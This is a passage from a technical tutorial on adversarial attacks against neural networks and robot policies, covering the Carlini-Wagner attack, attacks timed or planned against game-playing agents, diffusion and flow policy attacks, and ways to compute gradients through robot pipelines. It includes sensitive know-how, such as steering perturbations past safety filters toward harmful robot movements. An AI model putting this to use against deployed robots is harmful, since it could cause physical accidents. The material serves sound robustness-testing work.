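Carlini and Wagner developed the attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) to test defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attack succeeded on every image. On MNIST digits, distillation raised the average ℓ2 length of the perturbation it needed only from 1.76 to 2.2. Most of the older attacks had failed because distillation made the logits about 80 times larger, which caused the gradients they used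 to vanish.

The paper has three versions of the attack, which respectively minimise the number of changed pixels, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation and its ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 version is the best known.

### The ℓ2 attack step by step

The attacker picks a target option t and wants the shortest δ that makes the network choose it. Gradient descent can't use the condition "the network chooses t" directly, because it is either true or false and has no slope. Carlini and Wagner replace it with a loss that is zero or less exactly when the network chooses t:

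f(x′) = max(max Zᵢ(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ)

Here Zᵢ is the logit of option i, and the inner maximum covers every option except t. With κ = 0, the loss is the amount by which the best competing logit exceeds the target's, and it stays at zero once the target has caught up. The attack then minimises the perturbation and the loss together:

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The constant c sets the weight of the loss relative to the distance. If c is too small, the objective is lowest when the input is almost unchanged, even though the loss stays high.

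Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. The attack ensures this by searching over a new variable v for each pixel and setting x′ = ½(tanh(v) + 1). The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so every v gives a valid pixel. For example, a v of 0 gives 0.5 and a v of 3 gives 0.998. Carlini and Wagner avoided clipping pixel values after each step because it can disrupt optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. In their comparison, though, clipping did about as well with the margin loss (the changes had an average ℓ2 length of 3.41, against 3.47 with tanh), so the tanh substitution does not explain the attack's strength.

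The attack uses Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each variable using running averages of its past gradients. Plain gradient descent found equally good solutions but took longer. An outer loop searches for c by bisection, trying a smaller c when the attack succeeds and a larger one when it fails. In 70% of cases, the smallest c that worked gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one found at any c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

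Setting κ above zero makes the attack continue until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by κ. The perturbation is larger but less fragile. This matters on a robot, because a little camera noise may undo a perturbation that only just changes the decision. Rounding to whole brightness steps can also undo it. On ImageNet photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, the average ℓ2 length of the perturbation for a random target was 0.96, which is less than half a brightness step per colour value if spread evenly. Carlini and Wagner therefore round their images before counting a success, and repair any that rounding has spoiled by adjusting one pixel at a time.

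The attack as published is targeted. For an untargeted result, the tester can run it once for each wrong option and keep the smallest perturbation, which multiplies the computation by the number of wrong options.

### The stop-or-go policy again

The linear policy from the FGSM section has weights (2, −1, 0.5, −0.5) and starts with a margin of 0.5. If "stop" has a logit of 0 and "go" has a logit equal to the margin, the attack minimises ‖δ‖₂² plus c times the margin while the margin is positive.

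For a small c, the minimum lies at δ = −(c/2)w, where w is the list of weights. This leaves a margin of 0.5 − 2.75c, because the squared weights add up to 5.5. The margin reaches zero at c = 0.182. A bisection between 0 and 1 begins like this:

| c | ℓ2 length of the change | Margin left | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.213 | 0 | stops |
| 0.25 | 0.213 | 0 | stops |
| 0.125 | 0.147 | 0.156 | goes |
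| 0.1875 | 0.213 | 0 | stops |
| 0.156 | 0.183 | 0.070 | goes |

The search settles near c = 0.18 with the perturbation (−0.182, 0.091, −0.045, 0.045), which changes the most influential sensor most. FGSM has to change every reading by 0.125 to reach the same boundary, which gives an ℓ2 length of 0.25. The Carlini-Wagner perturbation is 15% shorter, but its largest single change is 0.182, so it would exceed an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15 while the FGSM perturbation would stay within it. Setting κ = 0.5 doubles the length of the Carlini-Wagner perturbation to 0.426.

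This search is unnecessary for a linear policy, because one ℓ2 gradient step of the right length gives the same answer. It is useful when the gradient changes direction as the input changes.

### Why the logit margin won

Carlini and Wagner tried seven loss functions on 1,000 MNIST attacks. These are the results for randomly chosen targets with the tanh variable. The average lengths include only successful attacks, so a short average with a low success rate is not an advantage.

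| Loss | Success rate | Average ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 |
| Margin between probabilities | 44% | 3.22 |
| Smoothed margin between probabilities | 44% | 3.47 |
| Shortfall of the target's probability below 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 |
| A logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 |
| Margin between logits | 100% | 3.47 |
| Smoothed margin between logits | 100% | 3.53 |

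The paper calls cross-entropy the worst of the seven, which is true only of the losses that always succeed. Its perturbations were 25% longer than those of the logit margin. Three of the others failed on about half the inputs. (The printed formula for the fifth loss takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive, so its exact form is uncertain.)

Carlini and Wagner trace the differences to c. A single value of c has to balance distance against loss, which works only if the slope of the loss stays similar throughout the descent. They found that the target's logit rises almost linearly between an image and its adversarial version, while the target's probability stays near zero for most of the way and then rises sharply. With the loss based on how far that probability falls below 0.5, the attack needed an average c of about a million to change the image at all, and a c that large then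 makes the loss term outweigh the distance term.

They apply the same explanation to cross-entropy, but it fits less well there, because the cross-entropy of a very unlikely target is steep from the start, with nearly the same gradient as the logit margin. A more likely cause is that cross-entropy keeps falling after the network has switched to the target, so the search keeps lengthening a perturbation that already works. On the stop-or-go policy with c = 1, the margin loss still gives a perturbation of length 0.213, but cross-entropy gives one of length 0.436. Cross-entropy matches the shorter length only if the search finds almost exactly the smallest c that works for it, 0.364.

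### What the search costs

To compare loss functions, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 search steps of 10,000 iterations each, or 200,000 gradients per input. They ran this many for completeness, but Adam came within 5% of the optimum in 1,000 iterations 92% of the time, so 1,000 iterations per step, or 20,000 gradients in total, would usually be enough.

The times below again assume 0.06 seconds per gradient, the speed of ADVLA. They are optimistic, because ADVLA's loss uses only the model's visual features, and a gradient through the whole policy would take longer:

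| Attack | Gradients per image | Time per image | Time for a rollout with 200 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0.06 seconds | 12 seconds |
| PGD, 10 steps | 10 | 0.6 seconds | 2 minutes |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 2.4 seconds | 8 minutes |
| APGD, 100 iterations | 100 | 6 seconds | 20 minutes |
| Carlini-Wagner, fixed c, 200 iterations | 200 | 12 seconds | 40 minutes |
| Carlini-Wagner, 20 × 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 minutes | 2.8 days |
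| Carlini-Wagner, 20 × 10,000 | 200,000 | 3.3 hours | 28 days |

Robustness tests need hundreds of rollouts. Trinh and colleagues, whose strongest attack on images was ten-step PGD, used about 520 GPU-hours for their 660 experiments on LIBERO. Carlini and Wagner sped up their tests by attacking hundreds of images at once on one GPU. A tester can't attack all the images in a rollout at once, because each image depends on the previous action, but can run many rollouts in parallel.

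Unlike a simulator, a moving robot can't pause while the attack runs. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, found that an attacker on the Atari game Pong, running at 60 frames per second, has 16.3 milliseconds per frame after the agent has made its own decision. FGSM took 1.3 milliseconds, so about 12 gradients fit in that time. They class Carlini-Wagner as too slow for real time but did not time it. At 1.3 milliseconds per gradient, an attack that needs 20,000 gradients would take 26 seconds.

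Using a fixed c instead of searching for one reduces the computation the attack needs. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025), a study of image classifiers, runs the attack for 200 iterations with c = 0.5, κ = 0 and a learning rate of 0.001. Settings like these can make an attack fail for reasons unrelated to the network. Adam moves each variable by roughly the learning rate at each step, so after 200 steps v has changed by about 0.2. On the stop-or-go policy, that shifts each reading by at most 0.1 and the margin by 0.4, and the robot still goes. A tester who reports that a policy resisted Carlini-Wagner should therefore give the number of iterations, the learning rate and the values of c.

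The other way is to compute the perturbation offline. Tekgul and Marchal used DeepFool, a faster method that also looks for small changes, to build a single perturbation over many recorded frames. For one Pong agent, this took 36 seconds in advance, and adding the perturbation to each new frame took 0.027 milliseconds. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, reports that such methods need tens to thousands of passes through the network beforehand and none during the rollout, but are less effective because the perturbation isn't tailored to each frame.

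### Choosing when to attack

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used Carlini-Wagner on agents that played the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. For each game they trained one agent with A3C and one with DQN. Their first tactic, the strategically-timed attack, perturbs only the frames where the choice of action seems to matter.

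At each step, the attacker subtracts the probability of the agent's least preferred action from that of its most preferred one, and attacks if the gap is at least β. For DQN, a softmax first turns the Q-values into probabilities. In Pong, the agent has little preference among actions while the ball is far away, so the gap is small. When the ball is about to reach the paddle, only one movement will return it, and the gap is large. With β = 0.5, probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 would trigger an attack, and probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 would not.

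Once the rule triggers, Carlini-Wagner searches for a perturbation that makes the agent take its least preferred action. The attackers choose this action because they want the agent to lose as much reward as possible, and any other wrong move might do little harm. The goal is demanding, as results on ImageNet show. Carlini and Wagner needed perturbations with an average ℓ2 length of 2.22 to reach the least likely class there, compared with 0.96 for a random class.

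Lin and colleagues used the ℓ∞ version. Minimising the largest change directly works badly because the gradient then affects only one pixel at a time. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold and lower the threshold by 10% whenever all the changes fit under it. Lin and colleagues stopped the optimiser once the perturbation was below 0.007, a little under two brightness steps. Stopping there, rather than continuing to look for the smallest change, made their attack close to one with a fixed perturbation budget.

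On average, attacking 25% of the time steps lowered the reward as much as attacking all of them. The DQN agents were more vulnerable than the A3C agents in all or nearly all of the games except Pong. Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger agents may also be more robust, but two training algorithms are too few to establish that.

The rule needs a probability or a Q-value for every action, so it doesn't work for a policy that outputs a steering angle or joint torques. It also evaluates each step separately, and later methods that predict the consequences of an attack needed far fewer steps.

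### Luring an agent to a chosen state

The second tactic of Lin and colleagues, the enchanting attack, tries to bring the agent to a particular state H steps later. This is the chosen-trajectory goal from earlier, and it needs more than an attack on single frames:

1. A video-prediction network, trained on recordings of the game, predicts the future frame that a sequence of actions will lead to.
2. A planner samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted final frames are closest to the target, and samples again around those.
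3. Carlini-Wagner perturbs the current frame so that the agent takes the first action of the best plan.
4. The game moves on one step, and the attacker plans again from the new state.

Replanning at every step lets the attacker recover when the agent does not take the planned action. Carlini-Wagner suits the third step because it can target any action the planner outputs.

To choose targets without bias, the team saved the game at ten moments, played random actions for H steps, and used the resulting state as the target. They restored the game and tried to lead the agent there. For H below 40, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the video predictions were less accurate. The paper's abstract includes the 70% figure but omits that it covers only three games.

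The test probably overstates how easily an attacker could cause a particular accident. Random play had already reached every target, and many may have been close to where the agent was going anyway. Lin and colleagues do not report how often an unattacked agent came close enough to count as a success. The two failures suggest that the main difficulty is predicting where actions lead. That would apply to robots too, because an attacker who can force any single action must still know which actions would cause the accident.

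Researchers have also used the attack to measure how robust agents are. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) adapts it to reinforcement learning by replacing the label with a target action and the logits with Q-values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021) uses it to find the shortest distance from an observation to one where the agent no longer takes its best action. Unlike a success rate at one perturbation budget, these distances show which states are fragile.

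### The margin loss on the iCub's camera images

A loss built on the gap between two scores also works when the size of the change is limited in advance. Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017), in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, used one to attack the vision system of the iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. The system crops an object out of the camera image, passes it through a network pretrained on ImageNet, and gives the resulting 4,096 features to a simpler classifier. Only that classifier is trained on new objects, because retraining the network on the robot would take too much computing power.

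Melis and colleagues used projected gradient steps instead of Carlini-Wagner. They maximised the target class's score minus the highest competing score, while keeping the ℓ2 distance from the original image below a limit. They argue that smallest-change attacks test a system incompletely, because the images they produce lie only just across the decision boundary. A system may reject such images and still accept ones that lie further inside the wrong class.

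The defence proposed by Melis and colleagues rejects an image as unfamiliar if no object's score is positive, and the robot can then ask a person for the right label. On 28 household objects and on a smaller set of seven, accuracy under attack usually fell more slowly with the defence than without it, and for very small perturbations it rose. They suggest that slightly altered images first land in a region far from all the training data, where the classifier rejects them. Larger perturbations move the features into the middle of another object's examples, and no change to the final classifier can then tell them apart. A smallest-change attack on the undefended classifier would have stopped before the features moved that far.

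The weakness lies mostly in the shared network. Random perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 10 moved the features by 0.022 on average, while adversarial perturbations of the same length moved them by 2.386, about 108 times as far.

All the tests used recorded images. In one, Melis and colleagues imitated a sticker by changing only the pixels of the label on a detergent bottle, but they did not print the sticker or show it to the robot. They also did not test what the iCub would do after mistaking one object for another.

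### Where the attack survives in recent work

The full Carlini-Wagner attack is hard to find in robot studies from 2025 and 2026. *AdvNav* (2026), which attacks navigation agents without access to their weights, calls it foundational but avoids gradient-based attacks, partly because of the computation they require. The simulation tests in *AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on VLA models, include PGD, FreezeVLA and the three losses designed for OpenVLA, but not Carlini-Wagner.

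The recent attack most similar to Carlini-Wagner is FAB, the smallest-change attack in AutoAttack. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) includes FAB in an automatic search for the best attack on agents that plan with a learned model of their world. The search also tries APGD with cross-entropy and DLR losses, although most tests of simulated agents leave APGD out. The study covers 46 Atari and continuous-control tasks for its main agent, DreamerV3. Every attack has an ℓ∞ budget, and each attack's score falls as its running time grows, so a method that needs 20,000 gradients per frame would be at a disadvantage.

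The margin loss has lasted better than the search around it, both inside PGD and APGD and as the basis of DLR.

### Replacing the margin for continuous actions

OpenVLA outputs logits, so the margin loss works on it, with one margin for each of the seven action values. An untargeted search for the smallest change would usually stop at a neighbouring bin, so the attack should target a distant bin.

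The Carlini-Wagner loss measures a margin between logits, so it has to be adapted for policies that don't output logits. In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) report using the attack on Atari games, a driving simulator with a continuous steering angle, and simulated walking robots. They describe the method only for a policy that chooses the most probable action, and do not explain how they adapted the loss.

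A direct substitute is to state how large an error counts as a failure. If a(x) is the clean action and τ the smallest error that matters, the loss can be

f(x′) = max(τ − ‖a(x′) − a(x)‖₂, 0)

The loss reaches zero when the action has moved by τ, and the rest of the attack stays the same. For the toy vehicle, which steers by a = 4(x₁ − x₂), the smallest change that shifts the steering by 0.4 is 0.05 on each sensor in opposite directions, an ℓ2 length of 0.071. As with FGSM, the search has to start from a slightly noisy input. For a targeted attack, the loss becomes max(‖a(x′) − a_target‖₂ − τ, 0).

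Tekgul and Marchal instead use the critic, a second network that some training algorithms use to estimate how much reward the agent can expect from its current state. They look for the smallest change that lowers this estimate by at least α. The tester doesn't need to decide which actions are bad, but does need the critic's weights. A policy trained only on demonstrations usually has no critic, and lowering the estimate does not guarantee a worse action. On two simulated walking tasks, Tekgul and Marchal found that attacks through the critic needed an ℓ∞ budget of at least 0.2 to fool the policy effectively, and they suggest attacking the policy's action distribution instead.

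## Getting a usable gradient through a robot policy

All four attacks need the input gradient, and backpropagation can compute it only if every operation between the camera image and the loss has a useful derivative. Most robot policies include operations that don't. A few of these block the gradient completely, while others leave a gradient that poorly predicts what the robot will do.

| Stage | Problem | Usual repair | Cost |
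|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing and rounding the image | The image library records no derivatives, and rounding has a slope of zero | Rebuild the step, or use a differentiable stand-in | The copy may not match, and the attack may need more iterations |
| Choosing an action token | The choice jumps from one token to another | Use the logits or a soft average over bins | The loss can improve while the action stays the same |
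| Generating tokens in sequence | Each token depends on earlier choices | Supply the earlier tokens | The gradient misses how one changed token alters the next |
| Random sampling | The gradient differs from draw to draw | Fix the noise, or average over draws | The attack may suit only one draw, or takes longer |
| Memory of past frames | The chain runs back through earlier frames | Backpropagate through them, or treat the memory as fixed | Heavy memory use, or no delayed effects |
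| Action chunks | The robot never executes some of the actions | Count only the executed ones | The tester must know how many the robot executes |
| Denoising steps | The chain is long | Attack single steps | The loss is only indirectly linked to the final action |
| Controllers and safety filters | Limits and if-then rules flatten the slope | Attack the network's output, then test with the filter on | The filter may undo the attack |

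### From the camera to the network

OpenVLA's standard software passes each image through PIL, a Python image library. Resizing is differentiable, because each new pixel is a weighted average of old ones, but PIL does not record the derivatives. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* therefore rebuilds the forward pass to start from the array of numbers that enters the network.

By that point, the software has normalised the image by subtracting a mean from each colour channel and dividing by a measure of spread. Dividing by 0.25 turns a change of 0.01 in the image into 0.04 in the array, so the budget needs rescaling for each channel, as the paper did. OpenVLA's two vision encoders also use differently normalised copies of the image, and an attack that changed them independently could produce a pair that no single image would yield. Perturbing one image and then normalising it with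 differentiable code is safer.

Rounding needs a different repair. Suppose the toy vehicle rounds its light readings to the nearest 0.1, and its left and right readings are 0.5 and 0.3. A tiny change to either reading doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is exactly zero. But lowering the left reading by 0.06 and raising the right one by 0.06 makes both round to 0.4, and the steering command drops from 0.8 to 0.

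Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, proposed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for such cases. BPDA runs the real operation in the forward pass but uses the derivative of a similar, smooth function in the backward pass. For rounding, that function can be the identity, which returns its input unchanged. The toy vehicle's gradient is then (−1.6, +1.6) again, and repeated small steps can add up until a reading rounds differently. *advertorch v0.1* (2019), an open-source attack library, includes a BPDA wrapper and notes that the identity version is also called the straight-through estimator.

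BPDA often needs more iterations because its gradients are slightly wrong. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in for the forward pass as well as the backward pass made the attack many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

A stand-in has to resemble the operation it replaces. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) describes attacks on image classifiers that first clean their input with a diffusion model. Computing exact gradients through the cleaning step is slow and uses a lot of memory, so attackers treat that step as the identity when they compute gradients. This is reasonable because the cleaned image looks like the original. A diffusion policy turns noise into movements, so the identity would be a poor stand-in for it.

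### Tokens and written plans

UADA replaces the choice of a single action token with a soft average over bins, much as a softmax does for DQN agents. Trinh and colleagues instead use the logits of DeepThinkVLA, which divides each action value into 2,048 bins. They record the tokens the model chooses on the clean image and raise the cross-entropy of those tokens.

OpenVLA generates its seven action tokens one after another, and each depends on the ones before it. For a targeted attack, Ye and colleagues supply the target's earlier tokens while computing the probability of the next. With M target tokens z₁ to z_M, the attack lowers

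−(1/M) Σ log p(zₕ | z₁, …, zₕ₋₁, image, instruction)

This keeps every term differentiable, and one forward pass covers the whole sequence. But during a rollout, the policy takes its own earlier tokens as input. If the attack fails to change the second token, the policy generates the remaining five from a sequence the attack never optimised for.

DeepThinkVLA's written plan causes a similar problem. For FGSM, Trinh and colleagues generated the plan once from the clean image and held it fixed while they computed the gradient. They then ran the model on the perturbed image and let it generate a new plan. The gradient therefore omits any effect the image has through the plan. That effect may be large, because the attacks changed the plans, and larger changes in the plan went with larger changes in the action (correlation 0.44). If their PGD attack used the same shortcut, DeepThinkVLA may be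 less robust than it appeared in their tests.

Ye and colleagues tested InstructVLA, another model that writes a plan, and their results also suggest that the plan matters. They used patches to redirect the robot to a different task. The patches succeeded in 8.8% of rollouts when optimised to match only the target actions, 11.2% when optimised to match only the target plan, and 64.0% when optimised to match both.

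The user's written instruction is also discrete, but it is an input, and a gradient step can't change text by small amounts. Attacks on text therefore need a different kind of search.

### Randomness, memory and unused actions

Suppose a diffusion policy passes an obstacle on the left for some noise draws and on the right for others. A perturbation computed from one draw's gradient may push the robot into the obstacle when it passes on the left and away from the obstacle when it passes on the right. The tester can fix the noise, which makes the search stable but may produce a perturbation that works only for that draw. The tester can instead average gradients over many draws, which is called expectation over transformation. *A Perturbation Resistant Transformation and Classification System for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes this method as a way to attack systems in which a single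 gradient is not representative. Averaging over ten draws takes about ten times as much computation as using one.

A policy with memory carries information from one frame to the next, so a perturbation at frame 1 can affect the action at frame 10. The exact gradient requires backpropagation through all ten frames. Treating the memory as fixed takes much less computation, but the tester then can't optimize the attack for delayed effects.

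Long chains also use a lot of memory, because backpropagation needs the intermediate values from every step. RD-VLA has this problem within a single decision, since it runs the same layers 12 times before acting. Trinh and colleagues used activation checkpointing, which stores only some of the values and recomputes the rest on the way back. The gradient is still exact but takes longer to compute. Checkpointing let them run the PGD attack that stopped RD-VLA from completing any tasks.

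When a policy predicts actions in chunks, the loss can include actions the robot never executes. With ScaleVLA, the robot discards half the actions in each chunk, but a loss over the whole chunk still includes them. Some policies also compress a chunk into a few discrete codes. Neighbouring code numbers can stand for very different movements, so a probability-weighted average of them is meaningless, and attacks usually target the code probabilities instead.

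### Controllers and safety filters

The network's output often passes through control code before reaching the motors. If the policy outputs 1.3 and the controller caps commands at 1, raising the output to 1.4 doesn't change the command, so the gradient through the cap is zero. The tester can take the gradient before the cap, or treat the cap as the identity function during backpropagation.

A safety filter may replace the policy's command, for instance by stopping the arm whenever a person is within 20 centimetres. The simplest approach is to attack the policy's output as if there were no filter, then run the rollouts with the filter on. This measures the whole system's behaviour correctly, but it may miss attacks that would get past the filter. A stronger attack adds a smooth penalty for commands that would trigger the filter, to steer the search towards harmful movements the filter allows.

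### Diffusion policies: the whole chain or one step

Every denoising step of a diffusion policy uses the camera image. The direct approach is to run all the steps, compare the final actions with a good sequence and backpropagate through everything. *Diffusion Policy Attacker* (2024) compares this end-to-end approach with DP-Attacker, which needs only one denoising step per iteration:

1. Run the policy on the clean image to get a good action sequence τ.
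2. Pick a random denoising step k and add the corresponding amount of random noise n to τ.
3. Ask the network to predict the noise from the noisy sequence and the perturbed image.
4. Change the image slightly to increase the error ‖n̂(τ + n, k, image + δ) − n‖², where n̂ is the prediction.

The policy was trained to minimise this error, so raising it should spoil the actions. In a targeted attack, τ is the attacker's chosen sequence, and the attack lowers the error instead, making the policy more likely to produce that sequence.

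The comparison used a policy trained to lift a cube, 50 PGD iterations per attack, and 50 rollouts. DDIM-8 is a faster sampler that takes eight denoising steps.

| Attack | Time per attack | Task success, untargeted | Task success, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 100% |
| End to end, standard sampler | about 70 seconds | 100% | 52% |
| End to end, DDIM-8 | about 6 seconds | 90% | 24% |
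| DP-Attacker | 1.3 to 1.8 seconds | 62% | 2% |

The exact gradient of the final actions was slower and less effective. The paper suggests that randomness in the sampling is the cause. Fresh noise changes the actions even without an attack, so the end-to-end loss can change for reasons unrelated to the perturbation.

The attacks had more severe effects on other simulated tasks. The table covers the transformer versions of the policies, trained on demonstrations by skilled operators. In PushT, the policy pushes a T-shaped block onto a target and is scored by how much of the target the block covers. The other tasks are scored by success rate.

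| Attack, ε = 0.03 | PushT | Can | Lift | Square | Transport | Tool hang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 92% | 100% | 92% | 86% | 86% |
| Random noise | 66% | 88% | 100% | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| Untargeted, new for each image | 19% | 2% | 62% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Targeted, new for each image | 10% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Untargeted, one fixed perturbation | 39% | 10% | 80% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
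| Targeted, one fixed perturbation | 46% | 8% | 94% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The target was 1 for every normalised action. The paper reports only task success, not how closely the robot followed the target.

DP-Attacker can also make patches. In the simulated scene, a patch covering about 5% of the image cut one policy's success rate on a can-moving task from 98% to 16%, but another policy still lifted the cube every time. On the tool-hanging task, a patch of random noise cut one policy's success rate from 86% to 12%, and the optimised patch cut it to 2%, so the gradient accounts for little of the optimised patch's effect.

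### Which flow steps to attack

In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) attack only the first step of a flow policy. They tested π0, which turns noise into an action chunk in ten steps, with a patch of 32 by 32 pixels in the wrist camera's view. Starting from the same noise, they compare the direction the network predicts from the clean image with the one it predicts from the patched image, and use PGD to increase the difference. This takes one pass through the part of the network that predicts the direction, instead of ten.

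Attack success in this study is the drop in task success as a share of clean success, averaged over four groups of LIBERO tasks:

| Flow steps attacked | Attack success |
|---|---|
| First only | 99.8% |
| First three | 77.5% |
| First five | 79.7% |

An early error matters because each later step starts from the wrong place. Attacking just one of the first six steps made nearly every task fail, while attacking just one of the last four had almost no effect.

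It is less clear why adding steps weakened the attack. Tae and Lee blame conflicting gradients. The gradients for the first and last steps point in partly opposite directions (cosine about −0.35), so they partly cancel when added. But the first step's gradient points in a similar direction to those of its neighbours, so over three steps they should cancel little. Five steps also did slightly better than three, and the results varied widely between runs.

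They also ran UADA, which optimises the final actions. Its attack success was only 13.2% on π0. On one group of tasks with π0.5, it averaged 34.7% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 46.2 points. One run at 100% and two at 2% would give those figures. The policy was evidently vulnerable, but searching through the final actions usually failed to find a working patch.

Other studies do not support attacking only the first step as a general rule. Pan and colleagues' attack on π0.5 became stronger when it compared all five flow steps. Ye and colleagues tried eight combinations of flow times, which run from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished action), in their task-redirection attack. Combining times 0.50 and 0.75 worked best on the layouts used to build the attack, with 95.2% success, though the worst combination still reached 87.2%. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested directly,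 is that disrupting the early steps is enough to make a robot fail, while steering it to a chosen task also requires control over the later steps.

### One attack on five kinds of policy

Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, compared five kinds of policy that learn from demonstrations. For each, they searched for a single perturbation that raises the policy's own training loss across all the demonstrations. They added it to every image from both cameras, with a budget of 0.0625. The figures are success rates before and after the attack, over 150 rollouts.

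| Policy | How it chooses an action | Loss the attack raises | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BC | Outputs it directly | Squared error | 97% → 7% | 76% → 0% | 50% → 0% |
| LSTM-GMM | Uses a memory of past frames to predict a mix of distributions | Negative log-probability of the demonstrated action | 95% → 0% | 90% → 5% | 51% → 0% |
| IBC | Samples many actions and searches for the lowest "energy" score | Energy of the demonstrated action relative to others | 76% → 69% | 2% → 1% | 0% → 1% |
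| Diffusion Policy | Removes noise in steps | Noise-prediction error | 100% → 47% | 97% → 0% | 96% → 1% |
| VQ-BeT | Picks discrete codes, then corrects the decoded action | Code loss plus correction error | 100% → 41% | 97% → 1% | 59% → 2% |

According to the paper's summary, white-box attacks reduced average task success by at least 65%. That figure comes from Lift, where average success across the five policies fell from 93.6% to 32.8%. IBC's success fell by only about 9% of its original value. On Can and Square, IBC almost always failed even without an attack, so those results can't be used to judge its robustness.

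Kalra and colleagues think IBC resisted the attack on Lift because of how it samples actions, but their attack method may also have contributed. IBC chooses an action through a derivative-free search, and the attack never differentiates through that search. It only makes the demonstrated action score worse than a set of random alternatives, which may not change the action the search finds. Perturbations computed on the other four policies did not harm IBC either, which is some evidence that IBC itself is harder to attack. A test that averaged over IBC's random samples, or a strong black-box attack, could help decide between the two explanations.

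### What a differentiable simulator adds

None of the attacks above needs a gradient from the simulator, because they differentiate only from the image to the action. This means they can't account for how an action now will affect the scene ten steps later. Most physics simulators don't provide a gradient for that, usually because they run as separate code that records no derivatives. Contact between objects also makes the derivative hard to use. If a gripper misses a cup by a centimetre, a slightly different command still leaves the cup where it was, so the derivative of the cup's position is zero. Once the gripper touches the cup, the derivative suddenly changes. Some simulators smooth out contacts to get a useful gradient, which makes the physics less accurate.

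Driving involves little contact until something goes wrong, so simple equations of motion are often enough. Suppose the toy vehicle moves forward one metre per step, each steering command a turns it by 0.1a radians, and its angle is small. After three steps, it has moved sideways by about

0.3a₁ + 0.2a₂ + 0.1a₃ metres

A steering error at the first step moves the vehicle three times as far as the same error at the third. A loss computed frame by frame weights these errors equally, but a gradient taken through the vehicle's motion concentrates the attack on the first step. The vehicle's new position also changes what it observes next, so the tester needs a differentiable camera model to include that effect in the gradient.

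Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022) used this idea in *KING* to generate dangerous traffic situations in the driving simulator CARLA by changing the paths of surrounding vehicles rather than the pixels. CARLA gives no gradient, so they backpropagated through a simple model of how a car moves, which only approximates CARLA's physics. Even with this approximation, the method produced safety-critical situations with a 20% higher success rate than black-box search.

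### Checking the gradient

**Finite differences can check the gradient.** The check changes one input value slightly in each direction, runs the policy both times and divides the difference in loss by the total change in the input. For the toy vehicle, left readings of 0.501 and 0.499 give losses of 0.038416 and 0.041616. The difference of −0.0032, divided by 0.002, is −1.6, which matches backpropagation. For a large policy, checking a few dozen pixels or random directions is enough.

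A finite-difference check needs the same random noise in both runs and enough numerical precision. Many VLAs run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the next value above 0.5 is about 0.504. A change from 0.5 to 0.501 would round back to 0.5, so the tester should use 32-bit numbers for this check. Finite differences won't match a stand-in gradient, since the real operation is flat or jumps, so the tester has to check instead whether steps along the stand-in gradient raise the loss.

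Testers can check that the gradient is not zero by counting the input values where it is exactly zero. If it is zero for nearly all of them, the cause may be a rounding step, a capped command, very large logits or a loss that compares the policy's action with itself.

**The loss should rise with the budget.** A larger budget still allows every smaller perturbation, so the highest loss found should never fall. If it does, the search has missed a stronger perturbation. More iterations should normally strengthen the attack too. In an ablation of DP-Attacker on the Lift task, the policy's success rate fell from 94% with 10 iterations to 80% with 20 and 66% with 50.

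Failure rates are less useful for this check because they can jump. The attack success of Tae and Lee's patch stayed at or below 8.2% for budgets up to 0.05, then reached 97% at 0.1. A flat result can also mean the attack has already done all the damage it can. Doubling the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 increased the average shift in RD-VLA's actions by less than 2%, but the robot was already failing every task.

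A black-box attack is another check, because it should not beat a working white-box attack with the same budget. Trinh and colleagues report that OpenVLA-OFT still completed 95.5% of its tasks under Square Attack, which uses random search, compared with 18.2% under PGD. PGD did more damage, as expected, but they allowed only 100 queries per attack, compared with 5,000 in AutoAttack, so a longer random search might have done more.

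## From one frame to a whole task

A correct gradient shows how to change a policy's output on one image, but the robot may still complete its task because the policy keeps receiving new images and can correct its course.

Suppose the toy vehicle follows a path and corrects half of its sideways error at each step. If an attack pushes it 10 cm to the left once, the error shrinks to 5 cm, then 2.5 cm, then 1.25 cm. If the attack repeats that push at every step, the error grows but levels off at 20 cm, where each 10 cm correction cancels the next push.

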